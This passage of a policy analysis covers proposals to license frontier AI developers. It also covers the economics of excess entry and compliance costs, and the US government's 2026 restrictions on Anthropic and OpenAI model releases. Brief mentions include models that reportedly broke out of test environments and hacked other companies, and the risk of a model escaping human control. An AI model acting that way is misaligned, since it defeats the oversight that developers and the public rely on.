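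Medical devices come closer to the ideal experiment, because the FDA has relaxed its rules for some types and not for others. The strictest rules require clinical evidence and cost a company about $75 million on average. The intermediate ones, which cost about $24 million, usually require only that a device be equivalent to one already on sale. Makers of the simplest devices usually only have to register. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2025) compared types that moved to less strict rules with similar types that didn't.

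| | From strictest to intermediate rules | From intermediate rules to registration |
|---|---|---|
| Entry by companies new to devices | Up about 600% | Up 72% |
| Prices of procedures using the device | Little changed | Down 32% |
| Serious injuries and malfunctions | No statistically significant change | Fell |

The 600 percent increase started from a very low level. In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, which addresses an earlier version of the paper, Fiedler put the rise in new devices of all kinds at 2.3 a year for each type, from a base of 0.5. He also described the safety results for the first group as mixed and somewhat noisy, so they could hide some additional harm.

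Devices became safer with less regulation, which Rogers attributes partly to lawsuits. A manufacturer could defend itself in court by showing that it had followed the intermediate rules, and it lost this defense when the rules no longer applied. Safety improved mainly at large companies, which couldn't escape a big judgment by going bankrupt.

All these devices were already well established, and the FDA relaxed the rules for types that it had reason to think were fairly safe. Rogers expects that relaxing the rules early in a technology's life, before anyone knows how it tends to fail, would bring more innovation but also more risk.

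## Texts of proposals to license frontier AI developers

As far as their published terms show, none of the main American proposals for frontier AI would limit the number of developers or charge a fee to keep companies out. Their sponsors want to prevent disasters and do not cite excess entry as a reason. The proposals could still affect entry through their rules on which companies are covered, what those companies would have to prove and whether the government could stop a release, and these rules differ from one proposal to another.

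Bullis's *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026) reported dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow by mid-September 2026. By December 4, Congress had not passed any of the leading proposals on frontier developers.

### Early calls for a license

In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke those licenses. He added that the rules should not hold back smaller companies.

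Two months later, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked for leading developers, described such a system more fully in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They proposed safety standards, a way to enforce them, and registration and reporting so that officials would know what companies were building. One option for enforcement was to require a license to release a frontier model or, more strictly, to train one. They recognized the danger of regulatory capture.

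In September 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal published a broader plan, under which an independent body would license companies that developed advanced general-purpose models or made AI for risky uses such as facial recognition. This could have included many small companies far from the frontier. In April 2024, Mitt Romney and three other senators proposed a narrower license, based only on whether a frontier model had adequate safeguards against biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. Romney introduced a related bill on December 19 (U.S. Senate, 2024), which lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later.

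Hawley and Blumenthal's bill of September 2025 would have required less than their earlier plan. Developers would have had to submit their most advanced models to testing by the Department of Energy, and would have faced fines of at least $1 million a day for releasing a model without taking part. Release would not have depended on the test results, which the department would have used to propose permanent rules to Congress.

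Altman had changed position by then. At another Senate hearing, in May 2025, he said that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. OpenAI's 2026 blueprint for a federal law is a compromise between these two positions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not block it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the requirement will have little force unless CAISI has enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. It adds that a vague duty to report "critical" incidents may be unenforceable. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and four years later "critical incident" still had no settled definition.

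### State laws that require disclosure

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to report incidents within 72 hours and to register with the state. Illinois has passed a similar law that also requires annual independent audits starting in 2028, a requirement that the law firm Morrison Foerster called a first for an American state.

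The American Enterprise Institute groups the three laws together because they rely on transparency. A state can fine a developer that doesn't publish its plan or report an incident, but a developer with a poor plan can still release its model because no official has to approve it. Customers and journalists can read the plan, however. Much of the laws' effect also depends on how officials apply them. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices to affect AI policy well beyond the state.

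The Great American AI Act, a federal draft of June 2026, followed the same approach. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft's requirements for safety plans closely tracked the state laws. The *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, lists the threshold for large developers as $500 million in revenue. CAISI would get $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and could charge fees to large developers and to the private organizations that evaluate them.

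A revenue threshold exempts most newcomers, but it can also exempt a rich company that has little to sell yet. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a test based on spending on AI research, which would cover such a company. They favor regulating large companies instead of individual models partly because some dangers arise before a release or without one. Thieves may steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or a company may use a dangerous model in its own research. Preventing either depends on the company's security and laboratory practices, which an official who only tests finished models wouldn't see.

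### Anthropic's two versions

In 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted only disclosure. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that he urged Congress to make developers publish their testing methods and their plans for reducing risk. In June 2026, he called for the government to have the power to block a release in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

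The essay argues that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law could easily have imposed pointless requirements and missed the real risks. Amodei now thinks the risks are clear enough, mainly because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview proved so good at finding ways to break into computer systems.

Amodei compares frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, and proposes an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration. A government agency, or private organizations it authorizes and inspects, would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model only if it posed unacceptable risks in those areas, and the law would include protections against political favoritism.

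Since the government could refuse permission, this would effectively be a license. A compute threshold treats companies of every size alike, so a newcomer would face the same tests for its first frontier model as Anthropic would for its next one. Amodei doesn't suggest there are too many developers, and the essay proposes no cap or entry fee.

Anthropic later drafted a bill that gave the government less power. Politico published the confidential text in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a license, although the essay had proposed that the government authorize and inspect private evaluators. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.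 The draft would also have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that part because the wording was not precise enough.

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four other members of the House on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees the same day.

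As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Every developer of such a model would have to publish a report on it by its release and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) gives the maximum fine as $1 million per violation per day.

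A developer counts as large if, over the previous three years, it took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A large developer would have to publish a safety plan, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it was following the plan. A developer counts as very large if it took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. A very large developer would also have to hire a private evaluator to judge whether the plan was good enough.

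The evaluators would need a government license, but the developers would not. An evaluator would report at least every six months and recommend corrections but could not veto a release. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. King, of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill and likes this arrangement because it keeps detailed technical standards, which would have to change with the technology, out of the law.

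Because the developer hires the evaluator, the evaluator might go easy on it, as critics said of the Boeing employees who checked aircraft for the FAA. To prevent this, the bill would require evaluators to show that they were independent of the AI industry, and they could lose their licenses if they missed serious problems in a model. However, people harmed in a disaster could sue a licensed evaluator only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Evaluators would therefore have little reason to fear lawsuits, though Rogers thought that such fear had made medical devices safer.

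The evaluator would mainly assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several listed ways, such as the model helping someone build a weapon or escaping human control. A very useful model could therefore lawfully pose more risk than a less useful one.

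### How the FRONTIER Act would treat newcomers

The thresholds exempt newcomers from most of these costs until they have grown, much as Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend. But a developer counts as large only if it passes both the revenue test and the spending test, so an independent laboratory could spend $20 billion without selling anything and still have to file only the reports required of the smallest frontier developer. If it never released a model, it would have to report serious incidents but publish almost nothing.

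Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them, and would have to review them at least every two years. They could therefore exempt ordinary models as computing became cheaper, but could not extend the law to a dangerous model that fell below the thresholds.

Companies that were already large when the bill passed would have a year to publish a plan and arrange an audit, while a company that became large a few years later would have only 90 days. That company could prepare as it approached the threshold, but the new duties might still take effect just as it was beginning to compete seriously with the leaders.

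The bill would also forbid a large developer to develop or operate a frontier model unless it files a statement identifying its major owners and pays a fee. Officials would have no grounds for turning a company away, so the requirement is closer to the registration of cafés in Blaby than to a license. The fee would cover only the cost of administering the register. A developer that failed to file would owe $10,000 a day, or about $3.65 million a year, which is small for a company that has spent at least $1 billion in three years.

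### Emergency orders and appeals

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order to stop a company from developing a model, using it internally or releasing it. The Secretary would first have to determine that the risk was both catastrophic and imminent.

A provisional order could take effect immediately and last up to 45 days. The company could ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order, but the same department would conduct the hearing. Courts could not review a provisional order before a final one replaced it, unless the company argued that the law was unconstitutional.

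A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it any number of times by making new findings each time. The company could challenge it in a federal court in Washington. The judge could set the order aside as arbitrary or unlawful, but not just for disagreeing with it. The order would normally stay in force during the case. Fines for disobeying it could reach $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

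These orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That could limit the informal approvals that the Center for American Progress has called de facto licensing, but officials might still be able to restrict a model under other laws if they gave a different reason.

The July version would also have prevented states from adding their own rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk, or requiring developers to get state approval before release. Congressman Jay Obernolte's office said the aim was a uniform national standard instead of a patchwork of state rules. Trahan released a revised version on November 19 that leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

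### Bills that would give the government more power

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act with two newer bills that go further. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act has the fewest specific requirements and would set no binding federal safety standards.

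Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19, and a discussion draft followed within about two weeks. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable if their models' unintended actions harmed outsiders. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other rules would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim considers far too long given how fast AI is advancing.

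Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It is the clearest licensing proposal of the three, because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Private organizations would do the evaluations, as in the FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect turn the Trump administration's current practice into law.

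The difference between requiring approval for models and letting the government block them matters most when officials are slow. A delay keeps a model off the market if its developer needs approval, but may let a dangerous model through if the government has to act to block it. American drug law moved from the second system to the first in 1962, when the FDA's failure to object stopped counting as approval. Delays in approval could also hurt newcomers more than incumbents, because an established developer can keep selling its previous model while it waits, whereas a newcomer may have nothing to sell until the government approves its first one.

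Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) described it in September, when no text was public. The bill would create a duty of care requiring companies to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would override state AI laws. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government should have and disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

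### Costs, caps and competition

The table compares the state laws with the main federal proposals, including the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

| Law or proposal | Who is covered | What they must show | Who decides on release | Who pays; cap on numbers | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Mainly frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | A published safety plan; independent audits in Illinois from 2028 | The developer | Developers bear compliance costs; no cap | Courts, for fines |
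| FRONTIER Act (July) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties for larger ones | Model reports, then audits and a licensed evaluator's review as they grow | The developer, unless the Commerce Secretary issues an emergency order | Large developers pay a registration fee and hire auditors; no cap | Department hearing, then federal court |
| Amodei's essay | Developers of models above a compute threshold | Test results on four dangers | The government could block a model | Payment not specified; no cap | Protections against arbitrary decisions |
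| Senate draft | Developers of the most advanced models | Design aimed at preventing catastrophes | The government could block certain models | None reported | Federal court |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier developers | Models that meet government safety standards | The Commerce Secretary could block a model | None reported | Sponsors promise due process |
| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | An evaluation by a private organization | The government must approve each model | None reported | Not reported |

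Sponsors say the purpose of these bills is safety. In the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs points to models that have broken out of test environments and hacked other companies. Maloy wants companies to show that they have "done their homework" before wide release, and neither sponsor complains of excess entry.

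The SAFE AI Act does include a different kind of limit. CAISI could make companies set and keep to bounds on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources they put into development. The aim is to stop AI from improving itself faster than people can supervise. This wouldn't cap the number of developers, but it could protect the leaders if officials applied the same percentage to everyone. Suppose the leading model scores 100 on some measure of capability, a newcomer's scores 50, and each may improve by at most 20 percent a year. The newcomer would never catch up with a leader that kept improving at the maximum rate, even if it could safely improve faster. Officials could avoid this by limiting only the most capable models.

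The July version of the FRONTIER Act mentions barriers to entry only for evaluators. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, would report each year on how many licensed evaluators there were, whether they could meet demand and what kept others out. If the government licensed only one or two, those evaluators could charge high prices or keep developers waiting. The largest developers would face those prices and delays directly, because smaller ones would not have to hire a licensed evaluator.

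## Calculations for frontier AI: excess entry and the cost of a license

Even a license meant only for safety could change how many companies develop frontier models. Losing one company would do little harm if there are already too many. Whether a license would cause that loss depends on how its cost compares with a developer's other costs.

### What it costs to stay at the frontier

*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates the computing capacity of five leading developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had almost three times as much as SpaceXAI. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* gives a slightly higher count, estimating that the law covers five to eight companies, including Microsoft. It adds that no current model reaches the law's compute threshold, but Epoch AI's *How many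 AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimated that SpaceXAI's Grok-3 passed it in February 2025. The Epoch AI paper also projected about 30 models above the threshold by the start of 2027, though one company may make several.

The best recent cost figures come from Anthropic, which published its accounts in October 2026 because it plans to sell shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that figure for the first half of 2026, up from $2.3 billion in the same period a year earlier. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of the 2026 amount went to serving customers, so Anthropic was spending at least $9 billion a year on computing for research and development. Its total compute spending has since risen to nearly $10 billion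 in the third quarter alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

Training the final version of a model costs much less than this. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch's estimates and puts the most expensive single run so far in the hundreds of millions of dollars. But a developer has to find out what works before it starts that run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, only a tenth of it on the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models it never released. The price of the final run could therefore understate the cost of entry tenfold.

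Companies behind the frontier spend far less. Denain and Wu report that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent $141 million and $216 million on research computing over twelve months in 2024 and 2025.

### Whether there are too many developers

Several conditions determine whether free entry brings in too many developers or too few.

| Condition | Pushes toward | What current figures cover |
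|---|---|---|
| Repeated experiments and training | Too many | Total spending, but not how much of it repeats rivals' work |
| Customers taken from rivals | Too many | Margins and market shares, but not who would have served an entrant's customers |
| Lower prices for users | Too few, if competition is fierce | Falling computing costs, but not the effect of one more developer |
| Differences between models | Too few | Use and revenue of open and closed models, but not the value of variety |
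| Knowledge that rivals can copy | Too few leaders, too many followers | How far followers lag |
| Harm to outsiders | Too many | No reliable estimate |

The duplication could be very large. If five companies secretly run the same experiments, society pays five times for one set of results, though the spending may be worthwhile if they test different ideas. Companies rarely reveal enough about their experiments for an outsider to tell which is happening.

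Removing a developer might also save less than that developer's budget. In the market example the entry cost is fixed, but an AI developer chooses how much to spend, and may spend more because its rivals do. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it can't get AI to speed up its own development. With four companies like this instead of five, each might still spend as much as it could raise.

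On the other hand, limiting entry may still save money. It can't recover what has already been spent, but if a developer's spending quadruples every year, as Epoch estimates Anthropic's does, its total spending so far is only about a third of what it will spend next year.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that its prices exceed its unit costs by a wide margin, as they must for business stealing to do harm. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, while the computing needed to serve customers cost less than $3 billion. When it loses a dollar of sales to a rival, it probably loses about 80 cents of profit, before expenses such as customer support. (This is an average, and serving one more customer may cost more or less.)

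It is much harder to tell how much business a new developer takes from others. Forkast reports that by early 2026 Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in share of language model revenue, with 31.4 percent to OpenAI's 29 percent. But Epoch AI estimated that both companies' revenues were growing quickly, Anthropic's about tenfold a year and OpenAI's 3.4-fold. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic did badly against its rivals in the third quarter because customers disliked several of its models, yet its revenue still rose 45 percent in three months.

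Growth doesn't rule out business stealing, since OpenAI might have served many of Anthropic's customers if Anthropic had never existed. In the market example, four-fifths of the fifth firm's output replaces output from the other four. The figure for AI could be much lower now because developers are short of computing capacity. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes an informal estimate that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models process, is growing about tenfold a year, while supply grows only three- or fourfold. A company that already sells all it can produce loses little when a rival enters with its own chips. But if the newcomer rents chips that existing developers would have used, it reduces their output even if it attracts none of their customers.

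Users might gain from lower prices, but competition is only one reason that prices fall. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that better chips and software are quickly making computing cheaper. To isolate the effect of entry, an economist would have to compare prices for similar tasks before and after a new developer entered the market. Anthropic's margins suggest that the leading companies aren't in the kind of price war that leaves a market with too few firms.

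Customers don't treat all models as interchangeable. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) cites research finding that closed models, which customers can use only through the developer or its partners, account for about 80 percent of use and 96 percent of revenue. They therefore earn about six times as much per unit of use as open models, which are often cheaper and increasingly comparable in performance. Perhaps closed models do some things better, in which case customers value the variety. But customers may also stay with closed models because of the cost of switching. Brookings gives this explanation, and the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favors limited regulation, says business users complain about that cost. In that case, a new developer might struggle to win customers even with a better product.

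Knowledge spreads quickly between AI companies. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), is about as capable in cybersecurity as the best closed models were six or seven months earlier. Yet in the year to mid-2025, Z.ai spent less than a twentieth as much on research computing as OpenAI had in 2024. Followers can read published research, hear rumors or train on a leading model's output. Anthropic says MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models.

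Leaders can't charge for what others learn from them, so there may be too few leaders. Copying makes following cheap, so there may be too many followers that win sales without adding much knowledge. If followers spend less on experiments, final runs should take up a larger share of their research computing. The share was 23 percent at MiniMax but only 12 percent at Z.ai, compared with 10 percent at OpenAI. Denain and Wu consider this evidence inconclusive.

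Harm to outsiders could outweigh all of these effects. Suppose each additional frontier developer creates a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, which is small compared with what a leading developer spends on research. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected harm is $10 billion a year, and the developer would have to provide very large benefits to outweigh it. We can't determine from past disasters which probability is closer to the truth. Excluding an American company might accomplish little if a foreign one took its place. Koonin (2026) points out in *Regulating AI Development* that a domestic regulator has no authority over developers in other countries.

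Anthropic's high margins and large fixed costs make excess entry plausible even without counting disasters. But they don't establish it, because spillovers and variety might be worth more than the duplicated spending.

### What a license would add to the bill

In the market example, the number of firms plus one is inversely proportional to the square root of the entry cost. A 1 percent rise in the entry cost therefore lowers the number of firms plus one by about half a percent. With five developers, that is 0.03 of a company. Since companies come in whole numbers, this is better read as a 3 percent chance of losing one, assuming we don't know how close the weakest is to breaking even. The entry cost would have to rise by about 36 percent to make the loss certain.

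Published estimates of compliance costs vary enough that they could support very different conclusions. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites two estimates for the European Union's AI Act. The first is up to €400,000 for some types of AI systems, which is about 0.3 percent of what MiniMax spent on research computing in a year and less than 0.01 percent of what Anthropic was spending in early 2026. The second is up to 17 percent of a system's total cost, which by the half-percent rule would create about an even chance of losing one developer in five.

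The higher estimate is a poor guide to frontier models. It dates from 2021, before the EU had written its rules for general-purpose models. It would also imply that Anthropic has to spend more than $1.5 billion a year on compliance for its research computing alone. The cost of writing a safety plan or hiring an auditor doesn't rise in proportion to the number of chips a developer uses.

The lower estimate may be too low. In a post for the American Enterprise Institute, an analyst called such estimates "notoriously unreliable" and asked chatbots to act as compliance officers under California's privacy rules. Officials expected a risk assessment to take 120 hours in the first year, but two of the chatbots estimated 400 to 580 hours. Chatbots' guesses are weak evidence, but even if compliance cost five times the €400,000 estimate, it would be less than 2 percent of MiniMax's spending on research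 computing.

It is also unclear how much each additional law costs developers. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* predicts that the burden will grow as they have to satisfy more governments. But CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that American state laws and foreign rules share many priorities, so one safety plan might satisfy several. California and New York, for example, define frontier models by the same amount of computing, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows.

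The EU estimates don't include the cost of annual audits or outside testing of new models, which could be the main expenses of an American license. The table therefore uses three hypothetical costs. The middle column is for a company whose spending on AI development has just reached $1 billion over three years, the point at which the FRONTIER Act could treat it as large.

| Yearly cost of the license | Share of Anthropic's research computing, early 2026 | Share of AI spending for a company just reaching $1 billion in three years | Share of MiniMax's research computing, 2024–25 |
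|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | About 0.01% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| $10 million | About 0.1% | 3% | 7% |
| $100 million | About 1% | 30% | 71% |

The same license is about 27 times as heavy a burden for the company in the middle column as for Anthropic. The burden would be heaviest for MiniMax, but its revenue is too low for the state laws or the FRONTIER Act to treat it as a large developer. If the license cost $10 million and every developer were the size of the company in the middle column, the half-percent rule would give about a 9 percent chance of losing one developer in five. But a company that wants to catch up with Anthropic will eventually have to spend on a similar scale, and by then $10 million would hardly matter.

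### Delay, doubt and free models

The half-percent rule counts only what a developer pays to comply, but waiting for approval could cost much more. Suppose a new model earns its money in the seven months before a free model catches up, and the developer spends two of those months waiting. The developer loses two-sevenths of the model's income. In the market example, this has the same effect as a 40 percent rise in the entry cost, and the number of developers falls from five to four. The loss would be smaller if the free models also had to wait, but their developers may be in countries where the license doesn't apply.

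Doubt about the outcome also discourages entry. Suppose each of the five developers thinks there is a 10 percent chance that officials will refuse its model after it has paid for training. Each developer's expected income falls by 10 percent, and if the decisions are independent, the chance that officials refuse exactly one of the five models is about one in three. A developer whose earlier models have all won approval may see little risk, so the doubt would mostly discourage newcomers and their investors.

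Developers of open-weight models have less income to pay for a license. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax had revenue of $53 million and expenses of $314 million in the first nine months of 2025, while Z.ai had revenue of $27 million and expenses of $312 million in the first half of the year. At that rate, a $10 million license would take about 14 percent of MiniMax's yearly revenue, compared with 0.03 percent of Anthropic's in early 2026. Profits are also a poor measure of what society would lose if such a developer closed, because people who download a free model benefit without paying for it.

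Developers of open-weight models would be unable to meet some license conditions at any price. A company that runs its own model can withdraw it if officials find a danger, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. This is a reason to check open-weight models more carefully before release, and also to expect that strict rules would keep many of them off the market.

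### Computing or the license as the barrier

Supporters of a license can argue that the price of computing already keeps almost everyone out. Anthropic has promised to spend $542 billion to $567 billion on future computing and infrastructure (Forlini 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Mowshowitz puts the total at about $800 billion, apparently by including more recent contracts, and reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion from investors. In 2024, Epoch AI predicted that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, which only the best-funded organizations could afford.

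Besides money, access to computing is an obstacle for newcomers. Anthropic rents most of its computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it, and it has warned investors that these companies may put their own needs first. Newcomers are in a weaker position than Anthropic because they have less to offer a supplier. The cost of an audit is trivial compared with these obstacles.

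Opponents reply that if computing requirements leave only a few possible challengers, losing one of them matters more. The R Street Institute describes AI rules as guardrails that also shield incumbents from competition. A long wait for approval could hurt even a challenger with billions of dollars to spend. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) suggests that raising money probably won't be the immediate limit on the leaders' growth. Investors may be less patient, though, with a newcomer whose product needs approval.

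The two sides may have different licenses in mind. If a license means filing a safety plan and paying for an audit, it probably adds too little to the cost of computing to keep out a serious challenger. If officials can take months to decide, or refuse for reasons that a developer can't predict, the license itself could become a substantial barrier. It would exclude the challengers least able to wait, which might not be the most dangerous. A firm deadline for decisions might therefore help challengers more than a lower fee, though it would give officials less time to find a dangerous flaw.

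## Government control of AI releases in practice

In 2026 the United States began to control some AI releases, although Congress had passed no law on frontier models. Officials relied on private requests and export powers, so part of the record comes from anonymous sources. China has required approval for public AI services since 2023, and India announced a permission rule in 2024 but soon withdrew it.

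### From a voluntary order to export controls

The American controls began with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organizations because of the model's hacking abilities. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* describes a newspaper report that the White House asked Anthropic that spring not to widen access. Officials reportedly feared that the model would reach the wrong people, and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both the government and more customers. Anthropic could in theory have refused, but that might have worsened its already bad relationship with the White House.

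President Trump postponed an order on testing AI models that he had planned to sign on May 21. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, reports that the delay followed calls from the former White House AI czar David Sacks and other technology leaders. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft gave the government up to 90 days with each model, while some in the industry wanted 14 days.

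*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House order that Trump signed on June 2, allows up to 30 days. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model before they release it to other "trusted partners," and can work with officials to pick those partners.

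On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license to export two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable was a version of Mythos with stronger safeguards, and Anthropic had released it to the public a few days earlier. Under the letter, any foreigner's use of the models counted as an export, even use by Anthropic's own employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

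Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the letter gave no details of the concern. The company believed someone had shown officials a way around Fable's safeguards. It replied that the technique had uncovered only a few minor software flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find.

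*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains why the letter surprised lawyers. The department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also advised companies three times that using software remotely was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give it power over remote access. The rule on military intelligence applies to particular countries, but the letter covered all foreigners worldwide. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

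On June 26, Lutnick let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 he withdrew the controls and announced that a license was "no longer required," as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports. The department did not give up the authority it had claimed, so it could try to reimpose the controls.

### OpenAI's limited preview

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). This was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI confirmed the request on June 26 in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) and said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

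CAISI then examined the model while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports, citing a source, that OpenAI received a green light on July 7. Sam Altman described the talks as a "collaborative back and forth" and, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026), said that OpenAI made many changes during them.

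| | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Already on sale | Before public release |
| Government's action | License requirement for exports | Request to limit the launch |
| Who could use it meanwhile | Nobody | About 20 organizations |
| Start | June 12 | June 26 |
| Return or public release | July 1 | July 9 |
| Length | 19 days | 13 days |

### The unpublished framework

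The government also gained a say over who uses the most powerful models. In July, CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the lists of companies given early access to their cybersecurity models. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, notes that the companies had previously chosen the recipients themselves, and that the White House still called participation voluntary. Approval could matter as much to customers as to developers, since a security firm with early access has an advantage over one without it.

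In early August, officials finished the testing framework that the June order had called for and showed it to several large companies, but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes a White House official saying that information isn't something "we are going to broadcast" just because it is unclassified. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on September 10 that the framework was still unpublished.

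Outsiders know about Trump's AI framework mainly from people who attended the briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework applies to closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. Officials from several offices take part in the review, which lasts up to 30 days. During that time, the developer has to keep the model in a high-security environment and limit its own employees' access.

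That last condition could hurt a developer more than the delay in sales, because leading companies use their newest models to speed up their own research. But companies have had serious accidents with models they were using only internally, and a review that did not cover internal use would miss those.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress argues that these steps together created a licensing system, though none did so alone. Its reason is that the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. It describes the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. OpenAI received its request within two weeks of that action and knew what might follow if it refused.

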